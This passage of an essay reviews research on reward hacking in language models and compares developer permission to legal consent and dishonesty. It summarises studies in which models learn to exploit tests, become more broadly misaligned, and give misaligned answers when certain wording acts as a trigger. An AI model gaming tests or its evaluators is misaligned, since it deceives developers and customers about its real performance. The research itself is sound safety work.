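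Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found the same effect in an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. When the model had permission to exploit the tests, it learned to do so, but it misbehaved elsewhere about as little as models that had never learned to exploit them. A British government team had less success. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, got several open models to reward hack reliably, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. Asking the models to hack produced the most misbehaviour on average, though Golechha and colleagues agreed with a reader that these results were too noisy to conclude much from.

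The parallel with consent does not extend to belief. In law, someone who sincerely believes the owner consented may not be dishonest, even if the owner never agreed. Jose and Stastny tried to give their model such a belief in advance by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to exploit tests, it misbehaved more than models that had received neither the documents nor permission.

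Jose and Stastny think the documents changed what the model said but didn't override the association it had learned earlier, and may even have strengthened it. The documents also described reward hacking as acceptable in general, which is closer to Gilks's opinion about bookmakers than to a belief that a particular owner would consent.

Permitting a behavior during training can also have lasting side effects. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for teaching, which no court would call dishonest to supply. The model later answered ordinary questions well, but when the researchers added wording like that of the teaching requests, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. The problem may be smaller in Anthropic's training, because in related experiments it shrank when models learned from their own answers or from examples that included reasoning.

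A developer's permission covers only the developer's own tests. If the model later games a customer's tests, the Ivey test requires a separate finding about what the model believed that customer had agreed to.

The model also spends its training practising exploits. In *Countdown-Code*, telling the model during training that it could hack nearly eliminated hacking once the researchers removed that instruction, but it was penalties that let the model's real performance recover and keep improving. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that varied safety training and preventing the reward hacking in the first place also worked in Anthropic's study. A developer who can repair the evaluator before training starts therefore has little reason to permit exploits.
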